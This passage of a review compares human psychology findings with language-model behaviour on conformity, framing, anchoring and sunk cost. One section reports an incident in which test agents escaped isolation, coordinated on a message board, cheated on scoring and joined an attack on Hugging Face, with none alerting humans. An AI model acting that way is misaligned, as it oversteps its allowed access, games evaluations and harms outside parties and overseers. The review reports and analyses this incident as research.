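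The effect is much smaller in models than in people, even after allowing for the models' lower starting point. In the study by Abrams and colleagues, people's odds of conforming were about 16 times as high with an in-group majority as with an out-group one. The models' odds were 2.4 times as high on average, and 4.5 times as high with the colours.

Oddly, the colours had the largest effect, even though being in Group Green has no bearing on whether someone can answer a science question. Human studies have also found favouritism between arbitrary groups, and Soffer and colleagues think that models picked up the pattern from text in which people trust members of their own group and doubt outsiders. They argue that sycophancy explains the result poorly, because a model trained to please might agree with everyone but would have no reason to agree less with a labelled group than with an unlabelled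 one. A simpler possibility is that naming two groups in the prompt implies that the difference between them matters. The prompt also mentioned a study with other participants, and a model may recognise such a famous procedure.

Asking the same models to explain their reasoning before answering halved conformity in the condition without groups, from 13.3% to 6.7%. The differences between groups also shrank, with conformity at 8.1% for an in-group majority and 5.6% for an out-group one, neither significantly different from 6.7%. These were conversational models instructed to explain themselves, so the result doesn't show how reasoning models behave. Lower conformity also isn't always an improvement. Soffer and colleagues cite work by Qu and others in which written reasoning also made models less willing to accept a correct majority.

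### An ally who doesn't help

Adding one dissenter had almost no effect on the models' average conformity, though a tester who knew Asch's work would probably recommend it because it removed about five sixths of the conformity in people. When one of the seven unlabelled participants gave the right answer, average conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. Five of the 12 models, each with 14 billion parameters or fewer, conformed more often with a dissenter than without one. The four largest conformed less, but only by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

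Having more allies did reduce conformity. On the eight tasks where Soffer and colleagues varied the number of allies from zero to five, the small models (up to 4 billion parameters) conformed on 27.8% of questions with no ally, 29.2% with one, 25.2% with two, 15.2% with three and 3.5% with four. With four allies, most of the seven give the right answer. The small models seem to respond to the number of votes for each answer, whereas Asch's participants conformed much less once the majority was no longer unanimous. The largest models were closer to the human pattern, since their conformity fell with each added ally, from 7.1% with none to 1.3% with three.

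Group labels made the failure worse. A correct ally from the same group as the majority did not change conformity, whether that group was the model's in-group or out-group. When the majority came from the in-group and the ally from the out-group, conformity rose to 21.4%, compared with 16.7% without an ally. With an out-group majority and an in-group ally, it fell to 5.2%. One explanation is that an ally with a different label draws attention to the division between the groups and strengthens its effect, whether it raises or lowers conformity.

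Credentials had a similar effect. When the prompt described the wrong majority as "safety-aligned" systems and said nothing about the model's own status, conformity rose to 19.6%. When it described them as unaligned, conformity fell to 6.2%. Average conformity was highest in the study, at 35.8%, when the wrong majority had a safety credential and a correct ally did not.

Studies disagree about whether allies reduce conformity. Soffer and colleagues mention one by Bellina and others in which even a small share of correct answers reduced conformity on visual tasks, and one by Liu and others in which a single correct ally increased it in most models. Human psychology doesn't predict that disagreement. A developer who runs several models together and hopes that one dissenter will protect the rest therefore needs to test that safeguard on those models.

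### Plausible words and a familiar plateau

Open-weight models with a few billion parameters are much less capable than the strongest systems. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou wanted a task as natural for a language model as comparing lines is for a person, so they had the models fill in a missing word. One of their ten sentences describes the "_____ destruction of the rainforest", which went ahead despite protests.

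Each model filled in each blank 100 times, which showed how often it preferred each word. GPT-6 Luna, for instance, most often wrote "relentless". The researchers then collected words that the model had never written for that blank and sorted them by whether they left the meaning of the sentence nearly the same, partly the same or largely different. Next came multiple-choice questions that set two words against each other, alongside two fillers. The model answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. The measure is the difference between the two shares:

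shift = (share choosing the group's word after seeing the group) − (share choosing it alone)

With ten participants, when the group chose another word that a model already favoured, that word's share of the model's answers rose by an average of 49 percentage points. When the group chose a word that the model had never written, the average shift away from the model's favourite was 30 points for a word close in meaning, 24 for one at a medium distance and zero for one far in meaning. All six models followed this pattern, although the shift between favoured words ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

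These figures aren't comparable to Asch's 32%, because the group's word usually wasn't wrong. A model that sometimes writes one word and sometimes another can take the group's choice without making an error. The words far in meaning are the nearest equivalent of an obviously wrong line, and the models never conformed to those. Asch's participants sometimes went along with errors of several inches, so a tester relying on his finding would have wrongly expected frontier models to repeat a glaring error on this task because ten others had made it. The comparison is loose, because nobody has given people the same sentences.

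Between favoured words, the shift grew with the number of participants, from 22 points with one to 49 with ten, but nearly all of the increase came by five. For every type of question that showed a shift, the average changed by less than 3 points between five and ten participants. As Rajasekaran and Vasileiou write, this contradicts the "intuitive notion" that conformity should grow with the group, but it agrees with Asch, who found the same kind of plateau in people. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou didn't test groups of three or four, so the models may have levelled off at the same size as people or slightly later.

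The start of the curve looks less human. A single participant produced almost half of the full shift, whereas a single opponent hardly affected people in the line experiment. This may be because choosing between two good words is harder than seeing which line is longer, so there is more reason to listen to even one other person.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compare a shift towards favoured words with informational influence and a shift towards other words with normative influence, though they don't claim that models experience social pressure. The second comparison is doubtful. A near-synonym that the model happened not to write is still a reasonable answer, so a model could adopt it because the group seemed informed. To find out whether a model responds to the social situation itself, researchers have to change that situation while keeping the evidence the same.

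### Named and secret ballots

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tested conformity on a question that has no right answer. They told a model that it was in a meeting of 20 people who would vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave the model a private preference, such as the apple, and told it that several colleagues preferred the banana. In one version, the ballot was named and everyone would see each vote. In the other, the ballot was secret. Nothing else changed, so the secret ballot is a good matched control.

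Four of the six models voted with their colleagues more often in the named ballot. The names barely changed how often GPT-5.1 conformed, but it conformed far more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Five of the six conformed more when a review was at stake, and four did when they would keep working with the same colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B didn't conform under any condition. Research on people predicts changes in these directions. Informational influence explains them poorly, because a named ballot doesn't make the colleagues better judges of fruit.

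These results are still weak evidence that models respond to pressure as people do. The model gave up a preference that the prompt had assigned to it a few lines earlier, and nothing depended on the choice. It also played a character with a name, colleagues and a performance review, so role-play could explain the votes, as it could in some of the persuasion experiments. The study repeated each prompt 120 times, but it ran three of the models at a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer every time, so the repetitions add little.

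Bito and colleagues also measured how two changes to the prompt affected the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B. One changed the ballot from secret to named. The other said that the colleagues had inspected the room, which should increase informational influence. The two effects pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers and became similar only in the last five. The researchers take this as a sign of two separate mechanisms. But the two sentences they added also differ in wording and subject, which would affect early layers anyway. A comparison with sentences that have no social meaning would show how much of the difference is due to conformity.

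Testers could check whether a named ballot also makes models give up correct answers. If it does, a secret ballot would be a simple safeguard in systems where several models vote. This is still a guess, because Bito and colleagues didn't test factual questions and Soffer and colleagues didn't vary whether answers were public.

### Human experts and AI peers

In the study by Soffer and colleagues, models conformed more to a majority of AI assistants (17.4%) than to a majority of humans (11.8%). In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) seem to find the opposite. They asked four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets. Before the model answered, the user said they had asked one, three, five or nine others, who had all given the same answer. The prompt described them as experts, friends or other language models, and their answer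 was wrong half the time.

When nine sources gave a wrong answer, the models agreed with them on 36.5% of reading-comprehension questions if the sources were experts and 16.0% if they were other language models. The figures were 39.0% and 15.5% on questions that need several steps of reasoning, and 63.9% and 38.7% on moral judgements. These rates include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. Without advice, the models made mistakes in 10% to 12% of reading-comprehension cases, so nine other language models added only about 5 percentage points, and nine experts about 25.

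Friends had about as much influence as other language models. A second experiment set one human against one language model. When the human was an expert, 81% to 95% of the models' changes of answer were towards the human, depending on the question set. When the human was a friend, only 28% to 40% were, so most were towards the language model. Such changes were uncommon, at 4% to 13% of answers.

The two studies are therefore compatible. The humans in Soffer and colleagues' experiment were ordinary participants, closer to the friends than to the experts. In both studies, humans without special knowledge had no more influence than AI systems, and sometimes less. Human experts had more influence than AI systems, but Bajaj and Tiganj didn't include expert AI systems, so the word "expert" may matter more than the word "human". The effect of safety credentials on AI peers also suggests this.

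Expertise makes advice more persuasive to people as well as to the models. The comparison is less clear for friendship. Psychology Rocks lists a 1984 study in which groups of real friends produced more conformity than Asch had found, while the models treated friends like any other source. But the friends in the prompt were the user's, and the model had no reason to treat them as close or well informed.

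How much weight a model gives to experts also depends on how researchers ask. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3, rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when the models saw how both had performed and had to choose one to rely on, they chose the algorithm more often, although the two had done equally well. This preference was weakest for predicting heart disease, where they chose the algorithm in 52.8% of cases and the human in 34.6%.

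### The Hugging Face incident

Soffer and colleagues introduce their study with a real attack by AI agents in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands) on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research investigated the incident and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

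Some of what the investigators describe sounds like conformity. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and one gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. The investigators found one agent that declined to take part because the activity was malicious, and none that tried to alert a human.

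However, the high rate of participation doesn't measure conformity, because agents could have joined in for other reasons. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, and copies in the same situation may make the same choice without influencing one another. Most of the agents had also reached the board while looking for ways to cheat, and other agents' messages gave them working methods of attack as well as an example to follow. When the investigators had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 participants, 97 showed an interest in how the exercises were scored, and 21 mentioned helping peers, empowering the group or returning favours. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. One OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed each other's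 requests.

In one case, a single objection was enough to stop an agent. The agent had access to somebody's email credentials and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. This resembles the effect of an ally in Asch's experiments, but the agents had developed a convention of vetoes, so the first agent may simply have been following it.

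To measure conformity, researchers would have to give the same agents the same means of attack with and without signs that other agents were using it, then vary the number of other agents or add a dissenter. Without such an experiment, the incident shows why group behaviour among agents matters, but not whether the factors that change how much people conform also affect agents.

### Which human moderators hold

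A tester who relied on the human findings would have been right about difficulty and expertise, but badly wrong about allies.

| Moderator | In people | In language models | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | More conformity when the lines are close in length | More on the tasks that other models find hard (Soffer and colleagues) | Yes |
| Expertise of the source | Experts persuade more | Nine wrong experts 36.5%, nine wrong language models 16.0% on reading comprehension (Bajaj and Tiganj) | Yes |
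| Size of the majority | Levels off at three or four | Levels off by about five (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou) | Mostly, but a single peer already has a large effect |
| Answering in public | More conformity than in private | More in four of six models, on a matter of taste (Bito and colleagues) | In most models, but untested on facts |
| In-group or out-group majority | 58% or 8% | 16.7% or 7.6% (Soffer and colleagues) | In direction, but not in size |
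| Size of the group's error | Some conformity even to gross errors | No shift towards words far in meaning (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou) | No, though the tasks differ |
| One correct ally | 32% → 5.5% | 13.3% → 14.1% (Soffer and colleagues) | No, apart from a small drop in the largest models |

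## Gain and loss framing in risky choices

In the conformity experiments, the prompt told the model what others had answered, whereas framing experiments change only the wording. Psychologists have a famous example of the framing effect and a mathematical theory of it that predicts which way a choice should move.

### The disease problem

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people and choose between two programmes for fighting it. Some participants saw the outcomes described as lives saved, and others saw them described as deaths.

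| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | One-in-three chance that all 600 will be saved, otherwise nobody will |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | One-in-three chance that nobody will die, otherwise all 600 will |

Both rows describe the same programmes, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. Yet 28% of participants chose the gamble when they read about lives saved, compared with 78% when they read about deaths.

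Jones and Steinhardt gave GPT-3 this problem and varied the gamble's chance of success. When the chance was near the original one in three, GPT-3 rarely chose the gamble if the prompt mentioned lives saved and chose it more often if the prompt mentioned deaths. When the chance was higher, it tended to choose the gamble under both wordings. Jones and Steinhardt suggested that people might do the same.

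### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky had published an explanation in 1979, which they called prospect theory. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In the disease problem, the wording sets that point. "Saved" invites people to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while "die" invites them to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss. A value function then describes how good or bad an outcome of size x feels:

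v(x) = x^σ for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses (x < 0)

An exponent σ below 1 means diminishing sensitivity, so the difference between saving nobody and saving 100 people feels larger than the difference between saving 500 and saving 600. A factor λ above 1 means loss aversion, so a loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good.

The values σ = 0.5 and λ = 2 aren't estimates from data, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

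| Wording | Value of the sure option | Value of the gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | ⅓ × √600 = 8.2 | Sure option |
| Deaths | −2 × √400 = −40.0 | ⅔ × (−2 × √600) = −32.7 | Gamble |

The reversal comes from diminishing sensitivity. Saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is less attractive than saving 200 for certain. But 600 deaths also feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is more attractive than 400 certain deaths. Any σ between 0 and 1 produces this pattern, and at σ = 1 the two options are equally attractive.

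Loss aversion doesn't affect the choice in this problem, because λ multiplies both options in the second row and cancels out. It matters when a gamble mixes gains and losses. With the same values, an even chance of winning or losing 100 is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, so people would refuse a bet that breaks even on average. The full theory also gives small probabilities extra weight, but the reversal doesn't depend on that.

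### Six models that answer directly

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) is the closest recent test of the disease problem. Its four stories put 600 people, 600 hectares of forest, 600 pieces of equipment or $600,000 at risk. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the gamble saves everything or nothing. In two stories the gamble succeeds one time in three, and in the other two its chance of success is between 10% and 50%. Each story has a gain version and a loss version. The six models answered without a reasoning stage.

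In some runs, before choosing, the models could open two, three or four of seven information cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The framing gap is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording. The models made 11,519 valid choices in total.

| Model | Safe choices without cards, gain and loss wording | Gap without cards (points) | Gap with 2 cards | Gap with 4 cards |
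|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% and 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% and 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% and 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% and 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% and 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% and 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models shifted in the same direction as people. The gap in the original human experiment was 50 points, and the models' gaps were roughly that size, with four larger and two smaller. The models' gaps also depend on the exact wording. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the stories without changing the numbers or the frame, the gap without cards varied between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

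With cards, 17 of 18 gaps were smaller than the same model's gap without them, although GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 became more sensitive to wording again as they read more. But most of the cards' details counted against the gamble, which gave a model that had been gambling under loss wording a reason to switch to the safe option. The cards also described outcomes both as kept and as lost, whatever the wording of the story. The prompt format changed too, because a model with cards chose which to open before answering. Any of these differences could have reduced the gap without making the model better at recognizing that both wordings describe the same choice.

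For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all the remaining gap came from the outbreak described as deaths. With cards, they chose the safe option in 73% and 66% of those runs, compared with at least 96.7% for every other story and wording. That version is closest to the second half of Tversky and Kahneman's famous problem, so the models may have learned the usual answer from their training text. The mention of deaths could also have caused the difference. A new story about lives, with a different structure, would help separate these explanations.

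Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original four stories to 198 students, who could open up to four cards. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a gap of 19 points before rounding. When they opened more, there was no clear gap. This comparison is exploratory. It can't show that information reduces framing effects in people, or that models are more easily swayed than students, because each topic appeared in only one wording, the gain stories always came first, and students decided how much to read.

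### Reasoning models and expected value

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models, some of them partly trained versions of others, with 360 people in the United States. The models and people chose between the gambles in the same three pairs. The paper also compared the models with an imaginary chooser who always takes the gamble with the higher expected value (average payoff).

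The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with those of the expected-value maximiser at 0.86 to 1, while those of the leading conversational models correlated at below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people. The closest of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5, correlated with human choices at only 0.42. People's choices correlated with the maximiser's at 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

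Training seems to explain the split. Among models with published weights, versions trained for mathematical reasoning fell into the first group, and conversational versions of the same models fell into the second. Later stages of post-training, including training on human preferences, made no systematic difference.

Reasoning models were also nearly insensitive to gain and loss framing, while conversational models were more sensitive to it than people were. Framing means something different here than in the disease problem, because Ge and colleagues turned gains into losses instead of rewording the same outcomes. One choice is between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500, and its loss version is between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. Because the gamble wins or loses 4,000 on average, a maximiser takes it in the first case and accepts the certain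 loss in the second. Ge and colleagues therefore score a chooser as consistent if it switches options when gains become losses.

A person who follows prospect theory also switches, but in the opposite direction, taking the certain gain and gambling on the loss. With the value function above, that person would get a perfect consistency score. This way of scoring may partly explain why people seemed less sensitive to framing than conversational models, which surprised Ge and colleagues. The result doesn't show that people would be less sensitive to framing than conversational models in the disease problem.

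Fitting prospect theory to the choices doesn't show how human-like the models are, either. Predictions from the fitted theory correlated at 1.00 with GPT-5.1's choices and at 0.79 with people's. The theory can describe an expected-value maximiser almost perfectly because it includes one as a special case, with σ = 1 and undistorted probabilities. The fitted parameters are also unstable. Two versions of the theory that fit the same human choices about equally well gave σ values of 0.87 and 0.04.

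### Stated odds and lists of past outcomes

The "DH gap" in the study's title is the description-history gap. In one condition, the prompt stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100. In the other, it listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, and the chooser had to work out how often each payoff occurred. Psychologists have found a similar gap in people, who often choose differently when they learn odds from experience instead of reading them.

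When given lists of outcomes, every leading model moved away from expected value and towards the human choices. The change was modest for leading reasoning models but large for leading conversational models and for smaller reasoning models with published weights. The prompts were far too short to exceed the models' capacity, and many models did better with 100 outcomes than with 20, perhaps partly because a longer list gives a more reliable picture of the odds.

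The form of the information affected both people and the models, but people moved in the opposite direction, towards expected value. A tester who had read only the human results from this experiment might therefore have expected lists of past outcomes to make a conversational model more rational.

### How much the story matters

The gambles in Ge and colleagues' experiments were not set in a story. For *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) wrote original scenarios about business, careers, sport and international conflict. Payne argues that models acquire the patterns described by prospect theory from language itself, including a tendency to take bigger risks when things are going badly.

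Payne tested five models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking stage. Every scenario offered a certain result, a moderate risk and a high risk, all with the same expected value. Payne scored these choices 0, 1 and 2, then subtracted the average score under gain wording from the average under loss wording. A positive difference means more risk-taking under loss wording, as prospect theory predicts.

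The results depended heavily on the scenario. One about a coach in a championship game produced effects between +1.40 and +1.84, close to the maximum of 2. In two military disputes, all five models took more risks under loss wording, though the effects were smaller and some could be due to chance. A scenario about a business merger produced little effect. In one about changing careers, all five models took more risks under gain wording, with effects between −0.37 and −0.60. They chose the safest job in 87% of decisions under loss wording and 42% under gain wording.

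Payne takes this variety as evidence that the models hadn't just memorised the rule "gamble when losing". That is reasonable, but some of the variety comes from differences in the facts of the scenarios. In the gain version of the championship scenario, the teams are tied with two minutes left, so a small certain lead could win the title. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and a small certain improvement is worthless. A sensible coach would take more risks in the second situation even without a framing effect. The career scenario has a similar problem, since a secure job is more attractive when the current industry is laying people off. The military scenarios are better evidence, because their two versions describe much the same situation.

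Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the decisions as purely mathematical problems, and the framing effect disappeared. Both models almost always said the options were equal, and when Payne made them choose, they always took the certain result under both frames. This fits the idea that the effect depends on a story. However, o3's solutions treat value as a linear function of the outcome (σ = 1), apparently because the problem specified it, and prospect theory also predicts no reversal in that case.

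Context matters to people as well. Payne cites work by David Mandel in which the effect in the disease problem largely disappeared once he accounted for how people interpret the numbers. If someone reads "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", for instance, the two versions no longer describe the same outcomes. So a model's sensitivity to context can be human-like in general. But Payne didn't give the scenarios to people, and we don't know whether they would also reverse in the career scenario.

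Payne's results on reasoning seem to conflict with those of Ge and colleagues. The reasoning models in Payne's study were no less susceptible to framing than the others. In the championship scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 scored +1.68 with thinking and +1.80 without. The disagreement may be due to differences in the gambles. In each of Ge and colleagues' pairs, one option has a higher expected value, so a model can choose by calculating. Payne's options have equal expected value, so a model that calculates correctly still needs another reason to choose, and it can find one in the story. In one military decision, o3 worked out that all three options had equal value and then picked the moderate risk, partly to signal resolve.

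The two options in the disease problem also have equal expected values. A reasoning model that ignores framing in Ge and colleagues' experiment could therefore still be swayed by framing in the disease problem, and Chandramouli and Gernand didn't test any reasoning models. Researchers could check this by changing the certain number of survivors from 200 to 190 or 210. If calculation keeps reasoning models from being swayed only when one option has a higher expected value, the framing effect should be strongest at exactly 200.

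### A reversed framing effect

The most puzzling result is in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), which studies whether longer reasoning reduces bias. The average framing score was −0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores are meant to indicate the human direction, and all seven models had negative scores. Reasoning can't explain the reversal, because the conversational models showed it too. Kraishan suggests, as one interpretation, that training on human preferences may have pushed models past neutrality.

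The test items came from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, which measures another type of framing. Psychologists distinguish three:

- Risky-choice framing describes the outcomes of a sure option and a gamble as gains or losses, as in the disease problem.
- Attribute framing describes one feature of a thing positively or negatively, and people then rate the thing. They might judge a supplier that delivers 90% of orders on time more favourably than one that delivers 10% late.
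- Goal framing stresses either the benefits of doing something or the costs of not doing it.

Malberg and colleagues test attribute framing. The model reads a percentage in its positive or negative form and gives a rating on a seven-point scale. It doesn't choose between a gamble and a certain option, so prospect theory's account of risk-taking doesn't apply. A reversal on this benchmark would not contradict the results on risky choices.

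But it would contradict Malberg and colleagues' own results, which showed an average framing score of +0.41 across 20 models, in the human direction. Kraishan used newer models, asked each question ten times and drew only five framing items from the benchmark, and any of these differences could matter. The printed formulas suggest a simpler explanation. Malberg and colleagues subtract the rating under negative wording from the rating under positive wording, while Kraishan does the reverse. Both then multiply by each test item's direction setting of +1 or −1, which Kraishan reports using as the benchmark specifies.

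Suppose a model rates the supplier 5 under positive wording and 3 under negative wording, which is the ordinary human effect, and the direction setting is +1. The two formulas give:

Malberg and colleagues: (5 − 3) ÷ 5 = +0.40

Kraishan: (3 − 5) ÷ 6 = −0.33

These invented ratings are very close to the two published averages. That may be a coincidence, and either study's code could differ from its printed formula. But if the formulas are accurate, Kraishan's seven models showed an ordinary attribute-framing effect, and the minus sign comes from the order of subtraction. Kraishan has released the scored data and analysis code, so other researchers can check.

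## Anchoring, sunk cost and the effect of thinking longer

Framing changes only the wording, while anchoring and the sunk-cost effect come from adding something that shouldn't matter, such as an arbitrary number or a record of effort already spent. Psychologists have measured both effects in people, and they have a theory that people make such errors when they answer quickly and can correct them by thinking slowly. Researchers can test this theory directly on reasoning models by comparing the same model's answers with and without reasoning.

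### The anchoring index

In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65, although everyone had watched the number come from a wheel.

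The anchoring index expresses this pull as a share of the distance between the anchors:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchors had no effect and 1 if the estimates are as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel, it is 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36. If anchors of 200 and 1,000 produce median estimates of 400 and 800, it is 400 ÷ 800, or 0.5, which is close to the 0.49 that Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman found when they introduced the measure in 1995.

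For anchoring, researchers can compare models with a human effect size, which they lacked for persuasion. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) puts the human range at 0.4 to 0.6 and reports that most of the models it covers were in or above that range. Reasoning models had the lowest values. Anchors also shifted older models' answers in the same direction as people's. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), which covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the higher anchor produced the higher answer in 151 of 162 comparisons.

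But an anchor can also be evidence. Someone who asks whether a bridge is longer than 1,000 metres probably has a reason for mentioning that number, so moving an estimate towards it can be sensible. The wheel of fortune rules out this explanation for people. The equivalent test for a model uses a number labelled as random in the prompt.

### Random numbers and reliable sources

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) ran this test with 50 questions about factual quantities. The anchors were the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5. One prompt presented the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, and another attributed the same number to a reliable reference source.

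Jhang's index uses ratios instead of differences, which suits quantities of very different sizes. If the truth is 600, the anchors are 400 and 900, and estimates of 500 and 750 give:

ln(750 ÷ 500) ÷ ln(900 ÷ 400) = 0.41 ÷ 0.81 = 0.5

| Model | Index for a random number | Index for a "reliable" number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.22 |
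| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | −0.37 |

The last two rows show little because their margins of error are very large. Qwen3-8B's 95% interval for random numbers runs from −0.23 to 2.23. In the first four rows, random numbers had almost no effect, so the version of anchoring that is most clearly an error in people fails the test of presence in these models. The answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved much further when the prompt described the number's source as reliable. That is a reasonable response, even though the number was wrong.

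GPT-6.1 Sol's knowledge of the answers explains only part of this result. On trial questions without anchors, 80% of its estimates were accurate enough for Jhang to count the answer as known, and an anchor isn't useful when the answer is already known. But the questions were the same under both descriptions, and GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates still moved towards the number described as "reliable".

A model's confidence may affect its susceptibility to anchoring more than its accuracy does. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, while unsure models remained susceptible even when they were right. People who are unsure of an answer also tend to be easier to anchor, so confidence seems to moderate anchoring in models as it does in people.

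### Sunk cost in agents that search

The sunk-cost effect is people's tendency to continue with something because they have already put money, time or effort into it. No choice can recover that investment, so it shouldn't influence what to do next. In a 1985 experiment by Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer, people who had paid full price for theatre season tickets went to more plays in the first half of the season than people who had received a discount. The strength of the effect also depends on who made the original decision. In 1976, Barry Staw found that people put more money into a failing course of action if they had chosen it themselves.

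In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) looked for this effect and two others in agents that search a collection of documents. They generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents, so that the agents couldn't answer from memory. An agent could run a search, which returned up to three titles with snippets, or open a document to read it in full.

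Xiao and Yu tested what they call anchoring by changing the order of search results, not by supplying a number. The first page contained one document supporting a wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one irrelevant document, and they swapped the first two. For sunk cost, they gave the agent a history of ten searches that pursued a false lead. For confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it.

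The columns below have the following meanings, with all differences in percentage points:

- Order, searching: how much more often the agent gave the wrong answer when the wrong document came first than when the right one did.
- Order, full text: the same difference when the prompt supplied all the evidence and there was nothing to search for.
- No choice: the share of search runs in which the agent declined to pick an answer.
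- Dead end: how much less often the agent found the productive trail after a false trail than after an equally long history of irrelevant searches.
- Wrong guess: how much accuracy fell when the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Model | Order, searching | Order, full text | No choice | Dead end | Wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% | 7.5 | −1.0 |
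| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (uncertain) | 0.0 | 27% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21% | 0.0 | 21.5 |

Fable 5 returned so many empty responses that even the direction of its order effect is uncertain. The dashes mark one comparison that Xiao and Yu didn't run and another that they excluded because too many responses were empty.

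The dead-end effect doesn't come from the length of the history. With no history, all nine models in this comparison found the productive trail every time, and eight still did after ten irrelevant searches. The ninth, Qwen3-Next, found it in 87% of runs after the irrelevant searches and in 23.5% after the false trail. The false trail had a much smaller effect, or none, on the other models.

Xiao and Yu also tested whether responsibility for earlier work affects models as it does people. They described identical work either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant, and detected no difference in any model. Qwen3-Next switched trails slightly less often after somebody else's work, the opposite of what Staw's finding would predict, though this could be chance. Most of the other models switched in the great majority of runs even after a dead end, so a difference would have been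 hard to detect.

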